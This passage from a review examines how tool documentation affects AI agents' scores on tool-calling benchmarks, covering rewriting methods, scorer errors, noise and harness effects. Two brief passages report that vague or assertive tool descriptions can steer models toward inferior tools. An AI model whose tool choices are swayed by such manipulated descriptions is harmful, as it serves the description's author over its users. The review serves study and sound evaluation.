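This scoring can miss a misunderstood rule. A call to `count_visits` with 31 March as the end date would run without an error, so it would count as a success.

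The table gives GPT-4.1's success rates on StableToolBench, a more repeatable version of ToolBench. None of the tools had appeared in Trace-Free+'s training.

| Description | Multi-step requests | Single-step requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.5% | 59.2% |
| Rewritten with general guidelines | 41.5% | 61.6% |
| Trace-Free+ | 44.6% | 60.7% |

Trace-Free+ raised success on multi-step requests by 11.1 points. A model that followed general guidelines without special training raised it by 8.0 points, so the training added about 3. On single-step requests, the guidelines alone did slightly better than Trace-Free+.

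EASYTOOL's descriptions produced worse results than the originals on this benchmark. In the hardest group of requests, GPT-4.1 completed 41.4% of steps with EASYTOOL's descriptions and 50.7% with the originals. Guo and colleagues attribute this to prompts designed for older models, but that can't be the whole explanation, because EASYTOOL's descriptions helped the same model on RestBench. With them, GPT-4.1 completed 52.5% of requests for a film database, up from 49.5% with the originals, and 43.2% for Spotify, up from 34.9%. Compression may have removed useful details from this benchmark's descriptions and mostly clutter from RestBench's.

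### Revising text after an agent's failures

Lu and colleagues' program, DocsChisel, fits documentation to a particular agent. It runs the agent on practice requests, and a model compares the failed runs with the correct answers. The model selects which kinds of information to add, remove or refine, writes a new description and tests it on the agent. After up to five rounds, the program keeps the version that did best on a second set of requests.

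On 829 separate test requests, DocsChisel raised success by an average of 95.89% over the original documentation. This gain is relative, so a rise from 5% to 15% would count as 200% even though it adds only ten percentage points. Lu and colleagues found especially large gains where success had been low.

The paper's absolute figures are for GPT-4o on data analysis. It completed 56.25% of requests with descriptions rewritten by Claude Haiku 4.5, 35.63% with those rewritten by GLM-5 and 21.25% with those it rewrote itself. By comparison, GPT-4o scored 69.0% on Styles and Miller's corrected WorkBench with the original documentation. The tasks, harness and grader were different, but the gap suggests that documentation was not the only cause of the low scores in Lu and colleagues' tests.

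The test requests may also have resembled the practice requests, because many WorkBench tasks are nearly identical. Lu and colleagues split the requests so that each set had a similar mix of domains and tools, which could put versions of the same task in both the practice and test sets. A rewritten description might then include a hint that suits those tasks without explaining the tool any better.

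Success with DocsChisel was 46.11% higher, in relative terms, than with the better of DRAFT and EASYTOOL. Length does not explain its advantage over DRAFT, since both produced descriptions averaging about 189 tokens, compared with 153 in the originals. Unlike the other two, DocsChisel had information about where the agent failed and what the correct answer was.

### Learning what undocumented tools do

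Some tools have almost no documentation to rewrite. In *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH*, Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) hid or removed tools' documentation and tested whether agents could work out what the tools did. In their method, ToolObserver, an agent attempts tasks using the current descriptions, and an editing model then revises the descriptions based on the record of those attempts.

In one test, GPT-5 had a description of each function but no information about the functions' parameters. It completed no tasks at first because it kept calling the functions without arguments. It completed 86% of tasks with the documentation that ToolObserver wrote and 95% with the true documentation.

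The chess tests separate how much a description helps from how hard it is to discover what the description should say. GPT-5 chose which chess program would make each move, and the programs looked identical apart from their documentation. The table shows how often it chose the best program.

| | No documentation | Learned documentation | True documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs of different strengths | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% |
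| Specialists in different stages of the game | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |

With accurate descriptions, GPT-5 always chose the strongest program, so it could use the information. But picking the strongest program from stated strengths is easy. Choosing a specialist also requires judging the position on the board, and the model was right less than two-thirds of the time even with accurate descriptions.

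Another method, Play2Prompt, left the strongest program's description vague but described the second-strongest well, and GPT-5 then always picked the second-strongest. Thorough documentation can therefore lead a model to choose an inferior tool, which is a risk in any marketplace where developers write their own descriptions.

### Using rewritten text with another model

If rewriting adds facts that models need, the new text should help any model that lacks those facts. If the wording merely suits one model's habits, the benefit should shrink when another model reads it. Suppose D_A is the documentation tuned for model A, D_B is the documentation tuned for model B, and D₀ is the original. With the tools and harness fixed,

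transfer = (S(B, D_A) − S(B, D₀)) ÷ (S(B, D_B) − S(B, D₀))

A value near 1 means B gains about as much from A's documentation as from its own, and a value near 0 means B gains almost nothing from A's. The measure makes sense only if B's own documentation clearly helps B.

Existing evidence suggests that some rewritten documentation helps models other than the one that wrote it. ChatGPT wrote EASYTOOL's descriptions, and they also helped GPT-4. With them, two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, went from completing no requests to completing 37.3% and 47.0%. Part of their gain may have come from the shorter text fitting into the prompt, because the original documentation for seven tools would have taken up around 17,000 tokens. Qu and colleagues report that DRAFT's text also helped other models.

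More recently, Guo and colleagues gave the same Trace-Free+ descriptions to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on BFCL. All three improved, by at most about 2.4 points. These gains are small, but they are unlikely to depend on one model's quirks, since they appear in models from three companies.

Lu and colleagues did not test whether descriptions produced for one agent also work for another, although DocsChisel is the method most likely to produce text that suits only one agent. GPT-4o did best with descriptions that Claude wrote, so one model can write descriptions for another. But DocsChisel had tested each of those descriptions on GPT-4o.

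Different models can respond to the same surface cue, so even perfect transfer between models would not prove comprehension. Faghih and colleagues, for example, found that assertive wording in a tool's description made models from several companies more likely to call the tool.

### Comprehension and better descriptions

A gain from rewriting is hard to attribute to better comprehension because rewriting usually changes the facts, length, examples, layout and wording together. A tester could separate facts from style by comparing a polished `count_visits` description that omits the rule about end dates with a rough original that adds only "end_date not counted". If the rough version did better on questions about March, the added fact would explain the gain.

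In one example from Guo and colleagues, the original description of a tool for finding a scientific work's publication date had no instruction about titles. When a user asked about Newton's law of universal gravitation, the model entered "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title. After the description was revised to require a full title, the model entered *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*. The model could not have copied this title from the description, so it had to combine the new requirement with its own knowledge. But this is a single case that the researchers chose to illustrate their method.

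### Natural variation between tools

Instead of rewriting documentation, testers could compare existing tools, since some are documented well and others poorly. Most developers did not write their documentation with a particular test in mind. The simplest study would grade the original documentation of many tools and check whether models succeed more often with the better-documented ones.

A positive result would still be ambiguous. Popular tools have more users to report gaps in the documentation, and they also appear more often in training data. Simple tools are easier both to document completely and to use. Models could therefore do better with well-documented tools even without reading the documentation. But complicated tools need longer manuals, so thorough documentation might coincide with low scores even if it helps.

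These invented figures show how misleading the simple comparison could be:

| | Famous tool, thorough documentation | Obscure tool, sparse documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Score without documentation | 85% | 40% |
| Score with documentation | 90% | 60% |
| Documentation effect | 5 points | 20 points |
| Share of headroom gained | 33% | 33% |

The model scores 30 points higher on the famous tool than on the obscure one, but the famous tool's documentation adds only 5 points. A tester therefore needs to test the model on each tool with and without its documentation. Comparing the raw gains would still favor the obscure tool's sparse documentation, because scores on that tool have more room to improve. Comparing tools with similar scores without documentation would reduce both problems.

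There is a little evidence on whether well-known developers write better descriptions. Hasan and colleagues compared 23 servers from organizations such as GitHub, PayPal and Microsoft with 80 from the wider community, and none of the six quality scores differed significantly between the groups. Fame and description quality may be less closely linked than one might expect, but 23 servers are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The researchers also did not measure how popular each tool was.

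The most useful natural comparisons would keep the job the same. Wang and colleagues' groups of five servers could work if a model received one server at a time and the tester measured completed tasks instead of the model's choice, although the servers' code would still differ. An existing server and a modified copy of it are more closely matched. Hasan and colleagues give the example of a Yahoo Finance server and a copy with clearer instructions for dates. Both versions offer the same financial data under the same familiar name, so neither the name nor the subject could explain a difference in the model's calls. The tester would only have to check that the copy's developer had not also changed the tool.

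## Errors and confounds in measuring the effect

Rewriting a tool's documentation often changes scores by only a few percentage points. A faulty scorer, chance, or a change in the software around the model can change scores just as much. Any of these can create a false documentation effect or hide a real one.

### Scoring errors

It is hard to decide whether a tool call is correct. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) say this is one reason there was no standard benchmark of tool calling before theirs.

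Benchmark verdicts are still often wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed runs from four benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of 496 tasks (18.5%).

| Benchmark | What decides the score | Tasks reviewed | Disputed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Final database and statements in the answer | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
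| MCP-Atlas | A language model checks the answer's claims | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | The calls and the final state of a simulator | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | A language model judges the run | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

In one τ²-Bench task, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the scorer checked for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another task, a user wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a human without returning anything and passed because the scorer checked for an unchanged database.

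If such errors are equally common with and without documentation, they make the documentation effect look smaller. Suppose the scorer fails a share *a* of successful runs and passes a share *b* of failed ones. A true success rate S then appears as S(1 − a) + (1 − S)b, so

measured effect = (1 − a − b) × true effect

If a scorer marks 15% of correct calls wrong and 5% of incorrect calls right, both with and without documentation, a true gain of 20 points would be measured as 16. But documentation can also change how a model writes its calls. This can change the scorer's error rates and produce a measured effect even if the model makes no more correct calls than before.

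In *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, Chen, Chen and Kong (2026) gave models 300 BFCL questions, with or without a written skill drawn from a larger model's successful runs. The scorer required the labels `name` and `arguments`, so it rejected a correct call that used `function_name` instead. The skill raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 11.3 points, but by only 3.7 points when the scorer accepted equivalent labels. The same skill seemed to lower Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 11.7 points, but the loss was only 1.0 point with the tolerant scorer.

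A short text that specified only the required format raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 21.3 points, more than the full skill did. Teaching a model the right format is useful, but the resulting gain does not show that the model learned anything about the tools. Any test where the model writes its calls as plain text should therefore include a format-only control as well as the irrelevant-text control.

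Another check is to rescore the same outputs with a more forgiving parser. The parser in *AgentRobustBench* (2026) recognises many ways of writing a call, and the scorer then compares the tool and arguments strictly.

Huang found a similar mistake in the scorer for a BFCL experiment. The scorer rejected the number 2019 because the answer key stored the year as text, even though the schema required a number. Correcting this raised the score with the original documentation from 55.1% to 59.1%, a bigger change than either rewriting method produced on the same questions.

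Vaghasiya and colleagues built an alternative, Tool-Veritas, which first checks whether the required changes happened and uses a model judge only for qualities such as clear communication. It agreed with experts on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%). But the tasks were fairly easy. The experts passed 365 of the runs, so a scorer that passed every run would have agreed with them 87% of the time.

### Chance differences between runs

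Scores can vary between runs even with a perfect scorer, because the model may behave differently each time. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks 23 times with the same model and settings, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The standard deviation was 5.4 points, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 5.4 × √2, or about 7.6 points. If a tester ran the benchmark once with documentation and once without, a difference of up to about 15 points could be due to chance.

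If every task had the same 69.4% chance of success in every run, the score's standard deviation would be √(0.694 × 0.306 ÷ 95), or 4.7 points. The actual scores varied at least that much. Some of the variation came from the judge, which wrote new criteria for each task every time. The researchers did not rescore a fixed set of transcripts, which would have shown how much of the variation came from the judge and how much from the agent.

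Huang measured the noise floor of SPRING-5, the benchmark of 20 tools with planted documentation defects, by repeatedly testing each tool with unchanged text. For the weaker model, GPT-5.6 luna, the ratio between two evaluations of the same tool fell between 0.64 and 1.56 in 95% of comparisons. If a researcher counted a cost reduction of at least 10% as a win and an increase of 5% as harm, 11.9% of these comparisons would look like wins and 19.0% would look harmful.

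Huang had first tried an estimate that used existing runs. Rewriting methods often leave some tools' descriptions unchanged, so any difference between those tools' scores before and after rewriting must be noise. For the stronger model, GPT-5.6 sol, none of these comparisons looked like a win, whereas 9.2% did in the direct measurement.

The noise estimate based on tools with unedited descriptions was biased because the methods did not choose those tools at random. They tended to edit a description when something in a session drew attention to it, which happened more often with tools whose results varied. Only 11 of the 20 tools ever kept their original text in sol's runs. Their results had an average standard deviation of 0.026 between passes, compared with 0.134 for the other nine. The estimate left out the noisiest tools, so Huang at first concluded that sol was much less noisy than luna.

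Noise also limits how small a difference a benchmark can detect. Suppose one rewriting method lowers the cost of using a tool to 0.7 of its original level on average, and another lowers it to 0.9. The difference is 0.20, but it varies between tools, with a standard deviation of 0.45 in Huang's data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, a tester needs roughly

number of tools = (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ difference)²

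By this calculation, detecting a difference of 0.20 requires about 40 tools and detecting one of 0.10 requires about 159, close to the 39 and 162 in Huang's simulations. With its 20 tools, SPRING-5 would detect a difference of 0.20 only 54% of the time and one of 0.10 only 19% of the time. It therefore cannot rank the three weakest rewriting methods, which closed between 1% and 13% of the gap. Adding tasks for the same 20 tools would reduce some of the noise but would not make up for having too few tools.

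### Too little room for improvement

A benchmark can also miss a documentation effect when the model already answers most questions correctly. Huang tested two versions of an automatic rewriting method on 323 BFCL questions. One revised a description after sessions that a model judge had flagged, and the other after every session. Luna answered 59.1% correctly with the original text, which seems to leave plenty of room for improvement. But the two versions raised this by only 3.4 and 1.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the larger gain ran from −0.4 to 7.4.

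Huang then split the questions by whether the stronger model, sol, could answer them from the original text. The table shows how many questions luna answered correctly, calculated from the published percentages.

| Questions | Number | Original text | Flagged sessions | Every session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol answered correctly | 200 | 189 (94.5%) | 195 | 189 |
| Sol answered wrongly | 98 | 2 (2.0%) | 7 | 8 |
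| Functions with an undeclared parameter | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 323 | 191 (59.1%) | 202 | 197 |

In the first group, only 11 answers could improve, so even a perfect description would have raised the overall score by just 3.4 points. In the second group, revising after every session produced six more correct answers, a gain of 6.1 points (interval 1.0 to 11.2). Pooling the scores obscured this gain because it included 200 questions for which the documentation was already adequate. Even the better method left 90 of the 98 difficult questions unanswered.

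Huang judged that rewriting the tool's description could not fix 49 of the 121 questions that neither model answered. Ten of the 49 gave a date without a year, such as "March 14th", although the answer key required a particular year. In another ten, the key was inconsistent about place names, expecting "Vancouver" in one question and "Sydney, AU" in another. A tester who counts such questions as fixable will underestimate how much of the possible improvement a description achieved.

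Huang applies a similar rule to whole tools. A tool no longer measures documentation well if a stronger model solves its tasks almost perfectly with the defective description (a cost index below 1.35). Four of SPRING-5's 20 tools failed this check with sol, although their cost indexes with luna were between 4.0 and 18.3. Huang recommends naming these tools instead of quietly averaging them with the rest. Dropping them makes sense when measuring how much documentation affects sol, but would be unfair to sol in an overall comparison of the two models, because it removes the tools on which sol did best.

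The opposite check is whether a model succeeds with the best possible documentation. If it doesn't, something other than the documentation is limiting it. Huang's earlier benchmark, SPRING-2, failed this check. With accurate and complete text, the agent completed only 51 of 60 tasks and had a cost index of 3.43. That text closed only 37% of the gap to the ideal, while one automatic method closed 58%, so Huang did not use the benchmark to compare methods.

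In SPRING-5, one tool failed the same check in all six of luna's runs. Its honest description recommended an unnecessary confirming call, which luna made about half the time. Five other tools missed the ideal in at least one of those runs, and one of them missed it in five. The three tools with the largest misses had one or two sessions that luna did not finish. One unfinished session can greatly raise the cost index of a tool with few tasks, so a poor result in a single run may not be due to the text.

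Huang also adapted the retail part of τ-bench. With the original documentation, Luna already made the ideal number of calls for all seven tools, so there was no room for improvement and the formula for the gap closed divides by zero. Yet deleting the warning about "#" in order numbers had a large effect on one of those tools. A test that only tries to improve documentation can therefore miss how much performance depends on it.

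### The harness and the format of calls

The harness determines which tool descriptions the model receives, and *MedicalHarness* (2026) includes this choice in its definition of a harness. A comparison between harnesses may therefore include a difference in documentation.

The format of the calls can by itself have a large effect on accuracy. Models usually make structured calls, written as JSON. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) tested an alternative in which the model writes YES or NO beside each tool's name. Somma, Plante and Premji (2026), in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, repeated the experiment with 14 models and 8,560 trials. Accuracy averaged 62.3% with natural language and 47.4% with structured calls.

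The difference varied widely between models:

| | Natural language | Structured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.9% | 18.8% | +43.1 points |
| Mistral 7B | 39.4% | 0.0% | +39.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.0% | 31.0% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 81.9% | 80.3% | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.3% | 82.1% | −33.7 |

Two of the 14 models, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-VL, produced 627 of the 755 errors with structured calls. Somma and colleagues scored both at zero for structured calls, so part of the average gain from natural language reflects models that could hardly use the structured format. Claude's very low score may be due to how the researchers connected to it. Gemini's result rests on incomplete data, and all these models are now old. The tasks required only choosing tools, not filling in arguments, so the study does not show that natural language is better for ordinary tool calls.

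The main problem in measuring documentation's effect is that format failures can hide it. Mistral would have scored zero with structured calls however good the descriptions were. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports a less extreme case, in which models called the same BFCL functions through either JSON or a Python script. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 81.9% with JSON to 55.0% with Python, largely because it wrote the characters `\n` where the script needed a new line. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 82.8%, so which model scored higher depended on the format.

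A required format can also keep a model from reasoning before it answers. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports an experiment in which requiring an answer through a function call lowered accuracy from 60% to 10%, as the model wrote only the call's arguments and skipped its usual reasoning. If applying a documented rule requires reasoning, such a test could make the documentation look useless. Measuring the documentation effect in two formats would reveal this problem.

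### Error messages that supply what the text omits

A harness that returns informative errors can make documentation seem less important, because the model learns the missing rule after its first mistake. Suppose a model's first call is correct in a share *p* of tasks, and it corrects a share *r* of its wrong first calls. Then

final success rate = p + (1 − p)r

If documentation raises the first-call success rate from 40% to 80%, and retries recover 75% of failed first calls either way, the final success rate rises from 85% to 95%. The 40-point improvement in first calls adds only 10 points to the final score. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting first-call success separately, as Vaghasiya and colleagues do in Tool-Veritas.

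The harness determines whether an error reaches the model. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) compares two runs in which Kimi K3 had to edit an image. In both, the model wrote a command that left the image editor waiting forever. One harness, openJiuwen, stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model worked out that its script never closed the program, checked the image and passed. The other harness, PI, had no default time limit, so the model received nothing and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline. The second run therefore does not show that Kimi was unable to correct its mistake.

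The choice of harness can affect which model comes out ahead. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 and GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in the OpenHands harness, but in the PI harness Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. GPT usually set its own time limits in PI, which protected it from commands that never finished. Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for its 19-task deficit in PI.

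### Failed searches and prior exposure

When a harness makes the model search for tool definitions, documentation may appear to have little effect because the model never found it. Patel and colleagues added unrelated tools to BFCL questions until there were 128 tools. Average accuracy fell by about 2 points when the prompt contained all the definitions as JSON, but by 32 points when the models had to find them in files. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only 31 questions, and the experiment does not show how much of the larger loss came from definitions the models never found.

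Searching for documentation can also exaggerate the effect. A fuller description contains more words that match a request, so a search may find it more often even if the model understands it no better. The tester should record whether the right text reached the model, then repeat the test with that text supplied directly. The library study in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* did this, and the apparent value of examples shrank considerably.

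Prior exposure to a tool usually hides a documentation effect, because the model already does well without the text. Exposure to similar tools can instead cause failures that look like careless reading. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave models general work tasks in seven harnesses. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode but only 25.9 in Goose. In the 261 Goose runs they inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that Goose did not offer, 68 of them to `read` or `read_file`. OpenCode has a file-reading tool, while other models in Goose read files through its command line.

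Qwen was probably calling a tool it had learned in training instead of one from the list it had been given. These calls occurred in only 33 tasks, so they cannot explain most of the 39-point gap. Qwen also tended to stall in Goose after recovering from an error, without writing the files the task required.

A test may reward prior knowledge. In one experiment, Patel and colleagues asked models to write a Python script in which each call used the previous call's result. The models wrote the whole script before seeing any results, so they had to work out the intermediate values themselves. The scores therefore partly measured arithmetic or factual knowledge, which tool documentation does not provide.

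Testing the model without the documentation is the simplest check for prior exposure, and testing it on invented rules is a stronger one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, advises collecting specific evidence before excluding a high score for suspected memorisation. Examples include long verbatim quotations from a known solution, or a complete working answer to a problem that normally takes trial and error.

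### What this means for comparing models

A ranking based on one fixed text may hold only for that text, as the BFCL results of Chen and colleagues show for two models from the same family:

| Text added to the prompt | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 64.3% |
| Full skill | 69.3% | 52.7% |
| Required format only | 79.3% | 79.3% |

The larger model scores higher without added text, the smaller one scores higher with the full skill, and they tie when told only which format to use. All three comparisons used the same questions and the same strict scorer. Someone who tested only the full skill might have concluded that the smaller model was much better at using tools, when a large part of the difference was in how the models labelled their answers.

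Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, measured how much the gap between two models changes when a question's wording changes. For models *a* and *b*, D(w) is the difference in accuracy under wording *w*, and

spread = largest D(w) − smallest D(w)

One study tested six open models with five wordings. On questions about molecules, where a program could supply every answer, the median spread was 17 points when the models decided whether to call the program, but only 2 points when the prompt already contained its answer.

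Most of the instability came from changes in how often the models called the tool. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to count the non-hydrogen atoms in a molecule. It called the counting tool under four wordings and was right each time. Under the fifth, which put the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. A model's accuracy can therefore change with the wording even if it always uses the tool's answer correctly.

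The researchers no longer detected this extra instability on the molecule questions when they used a second description of the tools or the models' own tool-calling interface. They recommend testing several wordings and reporting both accuracy and how often each model calls a tool. The models had at most 72 billion parameters, so the best current models may be less sensitive to wording.

A strong model may use documentation even if its score barely changes when the documentation improves. It may have little or no headroom, as with luna on the 200 easier BFCL questions. Its gains and losses may also cancel out, or the effect may be smaller than the noise. Huang's results for sol suggest that lack of headroom explains the small change on four of the SPRING-5 tools. On other tools, sol did much worse than the ideal with defective text. With honest text, it missed the ideal on only two of the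 20 tools, in one run each. Sol evidently used documentation when it lacked the information.

The same test can show a smaller documentation effect in each new generation of models, even if the newer models read just as well or better, because stronger models can guess more of a tool's rules without documentation. To tell whether a strong model isn't using the documentation or already performs well without it, a tester needs rules that the model cannot guess, or two versions of a tool with opposite rules, each accurately described.

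### Which failures evaluators should fix

When a model fails because of poor documentation, evaluators who want to measure its capabilities must decide whether to count the failure or repair the text and try again. METR's 2024 guidelines on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full abilities, recommend repairing failures that are easy to fix and have little to do with capability. Under the guidelines, incorrect information about a tool in the prompt is a bug, and the evaluator should either fix it and rerun the task or count the run as a success. Failure to follow a simple format is also considered fixable, since a little extra training might correct it.

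METR advises leaving other failures in the final score, such as incorrect reasoning about a difficult technical concept or losing track of information from earlier in the task. Missing knowledge is fixable if a short general explanation of how the tools work would supply it and help on every task, but a missing fact that matters only for one task counts as a real limitation. Ambiguous instructions are still a bug, so a missing end-date rule for `count_visits` would probably be one, since 31 March is a reasonable reading.

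METR described these categories as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them. The categories are meant to avoid underestimating what a model could do after modest improvements. A tester measuring the documentation effect also has to keep the score from before the repair, because the effect is the difference between the scores before and after the repair. A tester comparing models should put the same effort into repairs for each one, because otherwise the model that received more attention may seem more capable.

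Evaluators can use Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, part of a UK government collection of AI tests, to check whether a model has trouble calling tools before they give it more complex tasks. If the model fails even simple calls, its later failures may come from the format or the harness. Passing does not rule out documentation problems in the more complex tasks, which have their own tools and descriptions.
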